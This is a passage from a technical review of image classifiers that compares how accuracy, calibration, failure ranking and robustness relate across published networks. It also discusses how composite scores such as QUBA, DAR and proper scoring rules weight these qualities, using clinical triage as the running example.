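IKL-AT's accuracy on attacked images was over four percentage points higher than that of standard adversarial training, but its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on both attacked and clean images. AUGRC still improved on attacked images because the accuracy gain outweighed the worse separation, but it got worse on clean images, where accuracy did not improve.

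Across clean and attacked images and four kinds of augmentation, IKL-AT raised average accuracy from 68.05% to 69.90% but slightly worsened average AUGRC, from 7.85 to 8.00. TRADES-AWP improved both, raising average accuracy to 70.29% and lowering average AUGRC to 7.68.

Nearly half of these networks' answers under attack are wrong, so high failure AUROCs do not make them safe. In a test with AugMix augmentation, Sournac and colleagues measured how many attacked images each network could answer if at most 5% of those answers could be wrong. TRADES-AWP could answer 26% of the images, IKL-AT 23% and a third defence 18%. If the networks had ranked all their correct answers above their wrong ones by confidence, each could have answered more than half.

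Evidential adversarial training (EV-AT) trains a network's confidence scores as well as its labels. The network outputs an amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the probabilities. With four classes, evidence of 8 for naevus and none for the others gives naevus a probability of 9/12, or 75%, while evidence of 80 gives 81/84, or 96%. During training, an attack algorithm searches for the image change that most distorts this evidence, and the network learns to keep the evidence stable.

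EV-AT had the best average accuracy (71.84%) and the best average AUGRC (6.52). Part of its success comes from the weight perturbation it shares with TRADES-AWP. When Sournac and colleagues removed that component in the AugMix setting, average accuracy fell from 71.5% to 68.5% and AUGRC worsened from 6.7 to 8.2, about the level of the earlier defences.

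## When accuracy improves, do the other qualities improve too?

Among published image classifiers, the more accurate ones tend to lose less accuracy when the images change. They are not reliably better calibrated, and their confidence scores are no more useful for identifying their mistakes. These findings come from surveys of networks that differ in training data, architecture and training method at once. When researchers compare networks that differ mainly in one of these, a gain in one quality often comes with a loss in another.

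### The Plex study

Tran and colleagues tested Plex, their attempt at a model that is reliable without special tuning, on ten types of task:

| Area | Types of task |
| --- | --- |
| Uncertainty | Calibration; selective prediction; detection of new classes; label uncertainty (matching the spread of opinion when human raters disagree) |
| Robust generalisation | In-distribution data; covariate shift; subpopulation shift |
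| Adaptation | Active learning (choosing which examples to label); learning from a few examples; uncertainty after learning from a few examples |

Of the 40 datasets, 14 supplied examples for fine-tuning the models and 26 tested them on shifted data or new classes.

The Plex models start from large transformers. The largest image version described in detail has about 325 million weights and was trained on up to 4 billion web images, and the largest text version has about 880 million weights. Tran and colleagues added BatchEnsemble to these models, which approximates a deep ensemble with far fewer weights. Its members share one large table of weights, and each member rescales the rows and columns with its own multipliers. For a table of 1,024 by 4,096 weights, each member needs 5,120 multipliers, compared with 4.2 million weights for a separate copy.

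They also replaced the last layer. In the image models, the new layer estimates how unreliable the labels are for each input, so it can give less confident probabilities for an ambiguous picture. In the text models, the new layer is a Gaussian process, which becomes less certain the further an input's features are from those of the training data. BatchEnsemble worked best when used in both pretraining and fine-tuning, but the new last layers did about as well when added only for fine-tuning.

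Tran and colleagues summarised their results with a reliability score, a normalised average of 139 measurements for the image models and 54 for the text models. Larger models scored higher, and so did image models with more pretraining data. Moving up one model size took about four times as much computation, roughly the same as using an ordinary ensemble of four smaller models. With similar computation, the larger single model tended to beat the ensemble.

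### What pretraining loss predicted

Tran and colleagues then asked whether they could predict a model's reliability from how well it fitted its pretraining data. They correlated training loss with the reliability score for images and with its three parts. A correlation of −1 would mean that the score rose in a perfectly straight line as the loss fell.

| Part of the score | Loss on pretraining pictures | Loss on CIFAR-10 | Loss on CIFAR-100 | Loss on ImageNet |
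| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall | −0.977 | −0.494 | −0.517 | −0.566 |
| Robustness | −0.973 | −0.909 | −0.965 | −0.957 |
| Uncertainty | −0.762 | 0.173 | −0.271 | 0.038 |
| Adaptation | −0.982 | −0.376 | −0.360 | 0.440 |

Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that a straight line accounts for. Pretraining loss accounts for 95% of the variation in the overall score but only 58% in the uncertainty part. Training loss on ImageNet predicts the robustness part almost as well as pretraining loss does, but it does not help predict the uncertainty part.

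The uncertainty part also mixes tasks that behaved differently. When Tran and colleagues compared loss on held-out pretraining data with each task separately, detection of new classes closely followed the loss, with a correlation of 0.99. The exceptions were ECE and failure AUROC. On ImageNet, failure AUROC rose slightly with model size, from 86.7% to 87.4% to 87.7%, but on CIFAR-10 it was 93.6% for the two smaller models and 89.2% for the largest.

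Pretraining loss was a poor predictor of Plex's calibration, but the calibration itself compared well. On in-distribution images, Plex's average ECE was about half that of the same transformers without the additions, and larger models generally had lower ECE.

The correlation of −0.977 is less surprising than it looks, because many of the 139 measurements are accuracies or proper scores. Both measure how well a model predicts labels, which is close to what pretraining loss measures. The models also share one basic design and range from 22 million to 325 million weights. The result is good evidence that scaling up this kind of model improves performance on most of the tasks, but it cannot show whether a more accurate network of another design would also be more reliable.

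### Nine qualities of 326 networks

Hesse and colleagues, whose study appeared in a journal in 2026, covered many more designs. They measured nine qualities in 326 networks that classify ImageNet pictures:

| Quality | Measurement |
| --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Share of clean ImageNet images classified correctly |
| Adversarial robustness | Share of clean accuracy kept under FGSM and PGD attacks |
| Corruption robustness | Share of clean accuracy kept on ImageNet-C |
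| Style robustness | Share of clean accuracy kept on sketches, renditions, restyled pictures, edge drawings and silhouettes |
| Calibration error | ECE combined with a classwise calibration error |
| Class balance | How evenly accuracy and confidence are spread over the classes |
| Object focus | How little accuracy suffers when the background comes from another class |
| Shape bias | How often the network goes by an object's shape when its texture suggests another class |
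| Size | Number of weights, where fewer is better |

The paper calls style robustness "OOD robustness", though the tests contain no unknown classes. None of the nine qualities covers how well a classifier detects unknown classes or ranks right answers above wrong ones.

Hesse and colleagues ranked all the networks on each quality and used Spearman's coefficient to compare the rankings. The coefficient is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Apart from calibration and size, most of the qualities improved together. More accurate networks tended to have better style robustness, adversarial robustness, object focus and class balance.

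The strong link between accuracy and class balance is partly arithmetic. If a network classifies 76% of images correctly, the standard deviation of its accuracy across classes can be as high as 43 percentage points. At 88% accuracy, the maximum falls to 32 or 33 points, because there are fewer errors to concentrate in a few classes.

Adversarial robustness did not correlate significantly with corruption robustness or style robustness. On this evidence, a network that resists attacks is not a safer choice for a clinic with blurry photographs.

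### Does calibration follow accuracy?

The published accounts of this study conflict on whether accuracy and calibration are related. The appendix reports that more accurate networks had significantly lower calibration error (p < 0.05; a correlation this strong would arise by chance less than one time in 20). Another passage lists only style robustness, class balance and shape bias as significantly correlated with calibration error.

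The disagreement may matter little in practice. With 326 networks, a correlation of only about 0.11 reaches that level of significance, so a significant correlation could still be far too weak to help in choosing a network. In separate results, calibration error tended to rise with accuracy among convolutional networks and fall among transformers, but neither correlation was significant.

The calibration measure is another problem, because a noisy or insensitive measure would weaken any real correlation. Hesse and colleagues multiply ECE by a classwise error and take the square root. To compute the classwise error, they sort each class's probabilities for all 50,000 test images into 15 equally filled bins of about 3,300 each. Only 50 of the images show that class, and most of them probably share the top bin. Tao and colleagues suggested that the same crowding explained their odd classwise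 results.

The finding does hold with plain ECE. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers from two public collections and found a correlation close to zero between accuracy and ECE. The result therefore depends on which networks a study includes, which may explain why the smaller studies in the previous section disagreed. Minderer and colleagues found that some of the most accurate families were also well calibrated, while Hekler and colleagues found the reverse for a newer set of networks on clean images.

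### Accuracy and the ranking of errors

Galil and colleagues also measured the failure AUROC of each network's softmax confidence, which ranged from about 77% to 88%. The rank correlation between failure AUROC and accuracy was 0.03, so accuracy was almost no guide to which networks had more useful confidence scores.

Within families of networks that share a basic design, the correlations were often strong, but they had different signs. In this table, a positive number means that the more accurate members of the family did better on the other quality:

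| Family | Networks | Accuracy and failure AUROC | Accuracy and calibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | 31 | 0.84 | −0.17 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.64 | −0.90 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.68 | 0.89 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 | −0.45 |

More accurate NFNet models were usually better on both other qualities, while more accurate EfficientNetV2 models were usually worse on both. Some of the families are small, so the exact correlations are not very reliable, but chance is unlikely to explain why ViT and XCiT have such large correlations with opposite signs.

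The difference can decide which network a clinic should install. EfficientNet-V2-XL had higher overall accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a smaller transformer. But no confidence threshold made more than 95% of EfficientNet's accepted answers correct, while the transformer exceeded 95% at every coverage below 50%. A clinic that required more than 95% could therefore use the transformer for nearly half of its images, but could not use EfficientNet for any.

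However, a network can have both high accuracy and good ranking. ViT-L/16-384 had the highest failure AUROC of the 523 networks and was the fourth most accurate. It could answer for 47% of the images and be correct on 99% of those.

Galil and colleagues also compared Plex with these networks. The largest Plex model had a failure AUROC of 87.7% on ImageNet, lower than ViT-L/16-384's 88.5%. Eighteen transformers pretrained on a much smaller dataset also scored higher than Plex, including two with only 22 million and 36 million weights. Plex was built for reliability across many tasks, so a lower score on one of them is not a serious failing, but its extra size and data did not guarantee better confidence scores.

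Confidence can also become more useful while accuracy stays the same. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved failure AUROC, which is possible only with more than two classes. Suppose one prediction has 40% confidence, with the other 60% split evenly among 15 classes, and another has 55% confidence, with the other 45% on one class. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 87% and the second to only 60%, so their order reverses. The networks that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, while those with a temperature above 1 more often got worse.

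### Changing one thing at a time

To see what a particular choice does, Hesse and colleagues also compared networks that were as alike as possible except in one respect. These are some of the results, with adversarial robustness as the share of accuracy that a network keeps under attack:

| Change | Networks compared with a standard version | Robustness to FGSM and PGD | Robustness to AutoAttack |
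| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |
| Self-supervised pretraining, then fine-tuning of the whole network | 25 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| A modern recipe with 600 passes through the data | 19 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Vision-language training | 24 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.01 |

The absolute scores in the two robustness columns are not comparable. Adversarially trained networks scored higher under AutoAttack than under the other test, even though AutoAttack is normally harder, probably because the two tests allowed different amounts of change to the image.

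Adversarial training shows the clearest trade-off. It raised robustness from 0.12 to 0.52 but cut accuracy from 0.82 to 0.74. Multiplying accuracy by robustness gives the rough share of attacked images that the networks still classified correctly, which rose from 10% to 38%. A clinic would therefore get about 8 more errors per 100 ordinary images and about 29 fewer per 100 attacked ones. This reduces total errors only if more than about 22% of the images are attacked. The clinic might reasonably accept the trade-off at a much lower attack rate if an attacker would target the few cases where an error does the most harm.

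Calibration also got worse across these 11 pairs. Grabinski and colleagues had earlier reported that it improved for a few residual networks. When Hesse and colleagues repeated the comparison with similar networks, they also found an improvement, with an average ECE of 0.27 for the standard versions and 0.09 for the adversarially trained ones. Both conclusions may be correct for the networks each group tested.

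The long training recipe improved adversarial robustness much less than it first appears. The network's resistance to FGSM and PGD nearly quadrupled, but under AutoAttack it kept only 5% of its accuracy, up from 3%. Corruption robustness, style robustness and class balance all fell. It is also unclear how much of the change came from the length of training. A version of the recipe with only 100 passes through the data already had a robustness of 0.32 to the simpler attacks, so something else in the recipe must account for part of the change.

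Over all 19 comparisons, the combined calibration error fell with the longer versions of the same recipe. But in five residual networks, plain ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.085 with 600 passes and to 0.103 with 300. A developer who applied the general finding to a residual network could make its calibration worse.

Self-supervised pretraining lets a network learn from unlabeled pictures, for example by filling in hidden parts. It improved most of the nine qualities when developers then fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet. But in a separate set of 13 comparisons, adversarial robustness fell from 0.20 to 0.10 when they froze the network and trained only a new last layer.

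Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text, and can then classify an image by finding the class name that matches it best. They were less accurate on clean images than comparable supervised networks, partly because they aren't trained on the ImageNet labels. Their calibration and corruption robustness were also worse, but their style robustness was much better. They took 14 of the top 15 places for raw accuracy on the style tests, and the best of them reached 87%, compared with 79% for the best network of any other kind.

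On calibration, this seems to conflict with Galil and colleagues, who found that CLIP, a vision-language model, tended to be well calibrated. The best CLIP version had an ECE of 1.3%, lower than that of 96% of the networks they tested, although it had an extra classifier layer trained on ImageNet. Galil and colleagues tested the original CLIP models, while Hesse and colleagues included many later ones trained on other data. Good calibration may be specific to some CLIP models rather than a general result of vision-language training.

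Two networks with equal accuracy can differ greatly in robustness and calibration. Hiera-B and a version of DINOv2 were both 85% accurate in the study by Hesse and colleagues. Hiera-B kept about twice as much of its accuracy under attack (0.23 against 0.12), but its combined calibration error was about 12 times as high (0.0130 against 0.0011). Readers can quickly find such pairs on the project's website by plotting any two of the nine qualities against each other.

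### Which networks do the comparisons match?

The effect of architecture is harder to isolate than that of a training method. Hesse and colleagues paired 46 convolutional networks with transformers of nearly the same size and found them equally accurate, but the transformers did better on almost every other quality. Hesse and colleagues warn that this comparison controls for less than their others do, because the paired networks can differ in how they were trained.

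*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, by Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, compares convolutional networks and transformers, each with supervised and CLIP training. The networks were chosen to have similar ImageNet accuracy and computing needs. Because accuracy is roughly constant, any large difference in another quality must have some other cause. The comparison can't show how that quality would change if accuracy rose.

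Galil and colleagues compared pairs of networks with the same architecture and training apart from the method under test. Distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce a teacher network's probabilities, gave the largest improvements in both failure AUROC and ECE. It often helped even when the teacher was much worse on both. Pretraining on a larger ImageNet collection slightly improved ECE but lowered failure AUROC.

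That only partly conflicts with the general finding of Hesse and colleagues that more training data improves most qualities, because failure AUROC was not one of the nine qualities they measured. A survey can therefore show that most qualities improved while leaving out one that a clinic needs to decide which cases to refer.

### When correlations and experiments disagree

Across the 326 networks, those with higher accuracy also tended to have higher adversarial robustness, yet adversarial training lowered accuracy. These findings are compatible because better data or a better architecture may improve both qualities, and these differences can dominate a comparison of hundreds of networks. A developer who switches to adversarial training but keeps the same data and architecture doesn't get those improvements.

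A correlation across published networks can even have the opposite sign from the effect of the change a developer is considering. Here are six invented networks:

| Pretraining images | Length of training | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | Short | 76% | 0.05 |
| 1 million | Medium | 78% | 0.06 |
| 1 million | Long | 80% | 0.07 |
| 300 million | Short | 84% | 0.02 |
| 300 million | Medium | 86% | 0.03 |
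| 300 million | Long | 88% | 0.04 |

For either amount of data, longer training raises both accuracy and ECE. The six networks form 15 pairs. In the six pairs trained on the same amount of data, the more accurate network has the higher ECE. In the nine pairs trained on different amounts, it has the lower ECE. Kendall's coefficient between accuracy and ECE over all six networks is therefore (6 − 9)/15, or −0.2. Someone who saw only that coefficient might expect longer training to improve calibration, but it makes calibration worse.

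Real surveys contain mixtures like this. Hesse and colleagues found that adversarial robustness correlated negatively with corruption robustness among convolutional networks but positively among transformers. Across all 326 networks, the correlation was not significant. Training data may explain part of the difference, since most of the convolutional networks were trained on the standard ImageNet collection, while a larger share of the transformers were trained on the bigger one. Among convolutional networks trained on the bigger collection, the negative correlation disappeared.

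Networks with a stronger shape bias tended to be more robust in the study by Hesse and colleagues, but even a consistent correlation may not be causal, so training for shape bias directly may not improve robustness. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization* (Gavrikov, 2024) found that biases in how networks process images were not enough to predict how well the networks would generalise overall.

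### How to test what causes what

Developers improve a network's accuracy by changing its data, architecture or training, and each change may affect calibration and robustness differently. It is therefore useful to train otherwise identical networks with and without one change, then compare their accuracy, calibration, failure AUROC and robustness.

Nakai and colleagues used this kind of design to study which measurements predict how much accuracy a network loses on corrupted images. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 while varying settings such as the learning rate, batch size and dropout. A single correlation over all the runs can reflect a few large changes, so they calculated Kendall's coefficient only within groups where one setting varied and the rest stayed fixed, then averaged over the groups. Among the six invented networks, the coefficient between accuracy and ECE is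 +1 in both groups where only the length of training varies, and −1 in all three groups where only the amount of data varies. The average over the five groups is therefore −0.2.

They also compared repeated runs from different random starts and gave little weight to differences small enough to be sampling noise. They looked at each setting separately too, because an average can hide a setting where the relationship reverses. The same design would work for testing whether changes that raise accuracy also improve calibration or the ranking of errors.

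To separate the effects of data and architecture, researchers would need to train each architecture on each amount of data. Two architectures, two amounts of data and two training recipes make eight combinations, and training each from five random starts would give 40 networks. The effect of architecture is then the average difference between the two architectures when data and recipe are the same. The experiment can also show whether extra data helps one architecture more than the other.

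If accuracy itself drove calibration and robustness, two changes that raised accuracy by the same amount should affect them similarly. If a larger dataset and a new training recipe each added two points of accuracy, but one raised ECE and the other lowered it, the difference would have to come from the changes themselves.

Such an experiment need not be enormous. Hesse and colleagues ruled out retraining all 326 of their networks on another dataset because they estimated it would take 3,260 hours of computing, or ten hours per network. At the same rate, 40 networks would take 400 hours, or about 17 days. Networks that learn from hundreds of millions of images would need far more computing, and they are also the networks for which the effects of data, architecture and training are hardest to separate.

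## Can accuracy, uncertainty and robustness be combined into one score?

A clinic can choose between two models without deciding which qualities matter most if one model is at least as good as the other on every measure and better on at least one. That model Pareto-dominates the other, and it has a better weighted average whenever every measure has a positive weight. If neither model dominates, then to rank them the clinic must judge how much of one quality is worth giving up for another.

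Dominance becomes rare as the number of measures grows. If two models each had an even, independent chance of being better on each measure, one would dominate the other a quarter of the time with three measures, but only once in 256 times with nine. Real qualities often improve together, which makes dominance more likely, but it is still uncommon. Hesse and colleagues report all nine measurements for their five highest-ranked networks and six popular ones, and none of these 11 dominates another. SwinV2-B comes close to dominating a version of ViT-B/16, beating it on eight qualities but having 87 million weights to its 86 million. If a clinic doesn't mind the extra million weights, it can drop size from the list, and SwinV2-B then dominates that version of ViT-B/16.

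Whether one network dominates another also depends on how researchers measure each quality. In the earlier example of effective robustness, network A dominates network B on clean and shifted accuracy. If researchers replace shifted accuracy with the share of its clean accuracy that each network keeps under shift, neither dominates, because B keeps a slightly larger share.

### Averaging raw scores or ranks

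A plain average of the measurements gives the most influence to those with the largest numbers. In the study by Hesse and colleagues, DINOv2-B has a calibration error of 0.0011, less than a third of the 0.0039 for EVA02-B/14. In a plain average, that advantage would count only as much as a 0.28 percentage point difference in accuracy. If model size were included in millions of weights, it would largely determine the average.

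Averaging ranks puts all the measures on one scale, but the result depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose network A is 86% accurate with an ECE of 0.03, and network B is 84% accurate with an ECE of 0.02. If only these two are compared, their average ranks are tied. Adding network C, with 85% accuracy and an ECE of 0.05, puts A ahead of B. Adding network D instead, with 80% accuracy and an ECE of 0.025, puts B ahead of A.

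| Networks compared | Average rank of A | Average rank of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A, B and C | 1.5 | 2 |
| A, B and D | 2 | 1.5 |

Adding C puts A ahead of B, and adding D puts B ahead of A, even though A and B themselves have not changed. Ranks also discard the size of each difference. When many networks have nearly the same accuracy, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can change a network's rank by ten places.

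### Standardised scores

Hesse and colleagues designed the QUBA score (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy) to avoid both problems. It measures how far a network is from the average network on each quality, in standard deviations, and takes a weighted average:

$$\text{QUBA} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,\frac{s_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the network's result on quality $i$, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation over the 326 networks, excluding the top and bottom 10%. Calibration error and size count with the opposite sign, because lower is better. The means and standard deviations stay fixed, so scoring a new network doesn't change the other scores.

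These are the default weights:

| Quality | Weight of each | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, calibration, class balance, size | 1 | 17% |
| Object focus, shape bias | 1/2 | 8% |
| Adversarial, corruption and style robustness | 1/3 | 6% |

Size therefore counts as much as all three kinds of robustness combined, and accuracy, calibration and robustness together make up only half the total weight. Hesse and colleagues left out OOD detection because the result depends on which detector a developer uses with the network.

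The five leading networks all learned partly from unlabelled images:

| Network | QUBA | Accuracy | Calibration error | Adversarial robustness | Class balance | Weights (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVA02-B/14 | 1.08 | 88% | 0.0039 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 87 |
| Hiera-B-Plus | 1.03 | 85% | 0.0130 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 69 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.96 | 87% | 0.0023 | 0.28 | 0.81 | 88 |
| Hiera-B | 0.95 | 85% | 0.0130 | 0.23 | 0.93 | 51 |
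| EfficientNet-B6 | 0.94 | 86% | 0.0048 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 43 |

EfficientNet-B6 beats Hiera-B on eight of the nine qualities but ranks below it, because Hiera-B's lead in class balance outweighs the other eight differences. Hiera-B-Plus ranks second, although its calibration error is more than three times that of EVA02-B/14. A clinic that uses confidence scores to decide which cases to refer would have good reason to reject Hiera-B-Plus.

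Some widely used networks rank far down the list, including ViT-B/16 at 124th and ResNet-50 at 214th. CLIP-L/14 is more robust to attacks and to changes in style than any of the top five, but it ranks 243rd, mainly because of its calibration error and its 427 million weights.

To check the score's stability, Hesse and colleagues drew 100 of their 326 networks at random, recalculated the means and standard deviations from those, and ranked all 326 again. They did this five times, and the rank correlation between the rankings averaged 0.97. The ranking therefore hardly depends on which networks from this collection are used to calculate these statistics. The check does not cover the choice of qualities or weights.

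They tested the weights by doubling them for one quality, or one group of qualities, at a time. The top five models stayed fairly similar when they emphasised accuracy, robustness or calibration, and EVA02-B/14 led under five of the weightings. When they emphasised class balance, the Hiera family led instead.

### How weights decide the winner

Suppose two networks have these standardised scores, where higher is better:

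| Network | Accuracy | Calibration | Robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Their ranking depends on the weights:

| Weights | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All equal | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy doubled | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Calibration doubled | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Robustness doubled | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If calibration and robustness each have a weight of 1, A wins when accuracy has a weight above 1.29. A reader who sees only "0.47 against 0.40" cannot tell that such a small change in weight would reverse the result.

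Measuring one quality several times has the same effect as raising its weight. If a benchmark included three robustness tests with the same standardised results and gave every test a weight of 1, A would score 0.40 and B 0.36. Hesse and colleagues gave each kind of robustness a weight of one third to prevent this. This problem can affect any average over many tests, such as the Plex reliability score with its 139 image measurements.

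Standardising also weights the measures implicitly. If the standard deviation among the reference networks is 4 percentage points for accuracy and 1 point for object focus, then 1 point of object focus counts as much as 4 points of accuracy. These weights depend on how much existing networks vary, which has little to do with what a clinic needs.

### One measure for every kind of test image

Standardising is necessary only because the measurements come in different units. *A comprehensive assessment benchmark for rigorously evaluating deep learning image classifiers* (Spratling, 2025) instead uses one measure for all test images, the detection accuracy rate (DAR), which is the share of correct decisions to accept or reject an image. A network accepts an image if its softmax confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise rejects it. The decision counts as correct if the network accepts an image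 it labels correctly or rejects one it would have labelled wrongly. Rejecting an image from an unknown class is always correct.

The threshold is set so that the network accepts 95% of the clean images it labels correctly. If it labels 900 of 1,000 clean images correctly, it accepts 855 of them. If it also rejects 60 of its 100 mistakes, its DAR is 91.5%, slightly higher than its ordinary accuracy of 90%. The same threshold applies to every other test. DS-F1 instead uses the best thresholds that a search can find on the test data, and AUGRC summarises all thresholds.

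Spratling tests clean, corrupted, adversarial, "novel" and "unrecognisable" images. The adversarial images come from AutoAttack under two perturbation budgets. Novel images show classes or textures missing from the training data, and unrecognisable ones contain shuffled pixels, random blobs or noise. The benchmark calculates the DAR for each type and then averages the five results, so that adding another set of unknown classes doesn't increase their weight in the score.

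These are DARs, in percent, for networks trained on CIFAR-100. The "small ResNet" has 18 layers, and the other three networks come from the RobustBench leaderboard for adversarial robustness. The last column gives the average without the unrecognisable images:

| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Adversarial | Novel | Unrecognisable | Average | Average of the first four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
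| Small ResNet, PixMix | 79.9 | 75.2 | 11.3 | 61.0 | 95.7 | 64.6 | 56.8 |
| XCiT-L12, a transformer | 76.0 | 72.3 | 58.9 | 34.2 | 60.1 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 80.1 | 73.6 | 62.3 | 45.6 | 8.0 | 53.9 | 65.4 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 80.4 | 72.7 | 64.0 | 42.9 | 5.9 | 53.2 | 65.0 |
| Small ResNet, ordinary training | 81.7 | 67.6 | 9.2 | 42.4 | 49.8 | 50.1 | 50.2 |

WideResNet-70-16 ranked first on the leaderboard, but it accepted about 94% of the unrecognisable images. Spratling argues that such networks offer little security, because an attacker could fool them with random images that take almost no effort to make. XCiT-L12 was only ninth on the leaderboard but had the best average of the CIFAR-100 networks taken from RobustBench. The small ResNet trained with PixMix had an even higher average, despite having almost no resistance to adversarial attacks. Across all the training sets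 that Spratling reports, the best average was about 77%.

A test of adversarial robustness alone would miss the weakness on unrecognisable images, but that weakness may matter less in some settings. A clinic's staff, for example, would probably notice if they had uploaded a picture of static. Leaving out the unrecognisable images puts both WideResNets ahead of XCiT-L12, with the PixMix network behind all three. Giving the five types equal weight is therefore a choice that affects the ranking, even though every type uses the same unit.

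The threshold also affects the ranking. When Spratling accepted 99% of the correctly labelled clean images instead of 95%, PixMix remained the best of five ways to train a small ResNet on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training fell from third place to last, and its average dropped from 63% to 48%.

In a clinic, DAR has the further drawback of treating a needless referral as just as bad as an accepted mistake. Suppose one network would label only 30% of a set of blurred photographs correctly and rejects all of the photographs. Its DAR is 70%, although a doctor has to read every photograph. Another network accepts them all and labels 65% correctly, so its DAR is 65%. Which network is preferable depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a referral.

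### The costs behind a proper score

Proper scoring rules also contain assumptions about how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a clinic has to decide whether to biopsy a lesion, and it scales its losses so that a needless biopsy has a loss of $c$ and a missed melanoma has a loss of $1-c$. If the probability of melanoma is $p$, the expected loss is $c(1-p)$ with a biopsy and $(1-c)p$ without one, so the biopsy has the lower expected loss when $p > c$. If the clinic considers a missed melanoma nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, $c$ is 0.1, and it should biopsy every lesion with a melanoma probability above 10%.

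Clinics differ in their costs, and a score can average over them. Let $\pi(c)$ be the weight it gives to clinics with cost $c$, and let $f$ be the model's forecast for one lesion. If the lesion is harmless, every clinic with $c$ below $f$ does a needless biopsy. If it is a melanoma, every clinic with $c$ at or above $f$ misses it. The weighted costs add up to

$$S_{\text{harmless}}(f)=\int_0^f c\,\pi(c)\,dc \qquad\qquad S_{\text{melanoma}}(f)=\int_f^1 (1-c)\,\pi(c)\,dc$$

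The slope of the left-hand expression is $f\,\pi(f)$. Dividing the slope of any such score by $f$ therefore reveals its weights:

| Score | Value for a harmless lesion | Slope | Weight $\pi(c)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score | $f^2$ | $2f$ | 2 for every $c$ |
| NLL | $-\ln(1-f)$ | $1/(1-f)$ | $1/(c(1-c))$ |
| Error rate | 0 up to 0.5, then 1 | A jump of 1 at 0.5 | All of it at $c = 0.5$ |

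The expression for a melanoma gives the same weights. Accuracy therefore suits only clinics that consider the two errors equally bad. The Brier score weights all values of $c$ equally. A clinic with $c = 0.01$ considers a missed melanoma 99 times as bad as a needless biopsy, and the NLL gives it about 25 times the weight of a clinic with $c = 0.5$.

Statisticians had worked out these weights by 2005. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, turn the idea into a general test. They call a metric "decision-aligned" with a family of decisions if some weighting of those decisions always ranks forecasts in the same order as the metric, including ties. The Brier score, NLL and accuracy pass for yes-or-no decisions, but Schneider and colleagues call the weights behind these metrics "pathological". The NLL puts its greatest weight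 on cases where one kind of error does almost no harm, so a clinic could biopsy everyone or no one. The criticism is weaker for the Brier score, which uses equal weights, a reasonable choice when nobody knows how much harm each error does.

### Why ECE matches no set of yes-or-no decisions

In the biopsy problem, each patient's cost depends only on that patient's forecast and diagnosis, and the total cost is the sum over patients. Changing one forecast therefore changes the total by the same amount whatever the other forecasts are. This holds for any weighting of the costs.

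ECE breaks this rule. Suppose one bin covers forecasts from 0.4 to 0.6 and contains two patients, only one of whom has a melanoma, so the observed frequency is 0.5. The model's forecast for the patient with the melanoma changes from 0.48 to 0.52:

| Forecast for the other patient | ECE before | ECE after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.52 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.48 | 0.02 | 0 |

The same change to the same patient's forecast makes ECE worse in one row and better in the other, which could not happen if ECE were a sum of separate losses for each patient. Schneider and colleagues prove that failure AUROC and a close relative of AURC can't be written as such a sum either, because each depends on how the predictions rank against one another.

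A clinic with 50 available appointments faces a different problem, since it has to pick the 50 patients most likely to be ill. None of these metrics is decision-aligned for this problem, not even the Brier score. For example, if no patient is ill, every choice of 50 is equally good, but the metrics still score different forecasts differently.

A metric that fails this test can still be useful for other purposes, but a better value doesn't guarantee cheaper yes-or-no decisions.

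### Choosing the weights openly

Schneider and colleagues propose replacing the hidden weights with explicit ones. For yes-or-no decisions they use a Beta(2, 10) distribution, $\pi(c) = 110\,c\,(1-c)^9$, which peaks at 0.1. Its middle 90% covers cases where a missed illness is between 1.7 and 29 times as bad as a false alarm. These are the resulting scores for a lesion that is a melanoma:

| Forecast of melanoma | Brier score | NLL | Beta(2, 10) weights |
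| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.549 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.003 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 | below 0.001 |

At a forecast of 50%, almost every clinic with costs in this range would already do the biopsy. Raising the forecast to 90% changes hardly any decisions, so this score barely changes, but the Brier score and NLL still improve a lot.

The team tested these "prior-weighted utility" metrics by ranking ten kinds of classifier on five tabular datasets. They compared each metric's ranking with the ranking by the actual cost of the decisions, using Kendall's coefficient. These are the medians over 100 repetitions:

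| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score | Prior-weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank marketing | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
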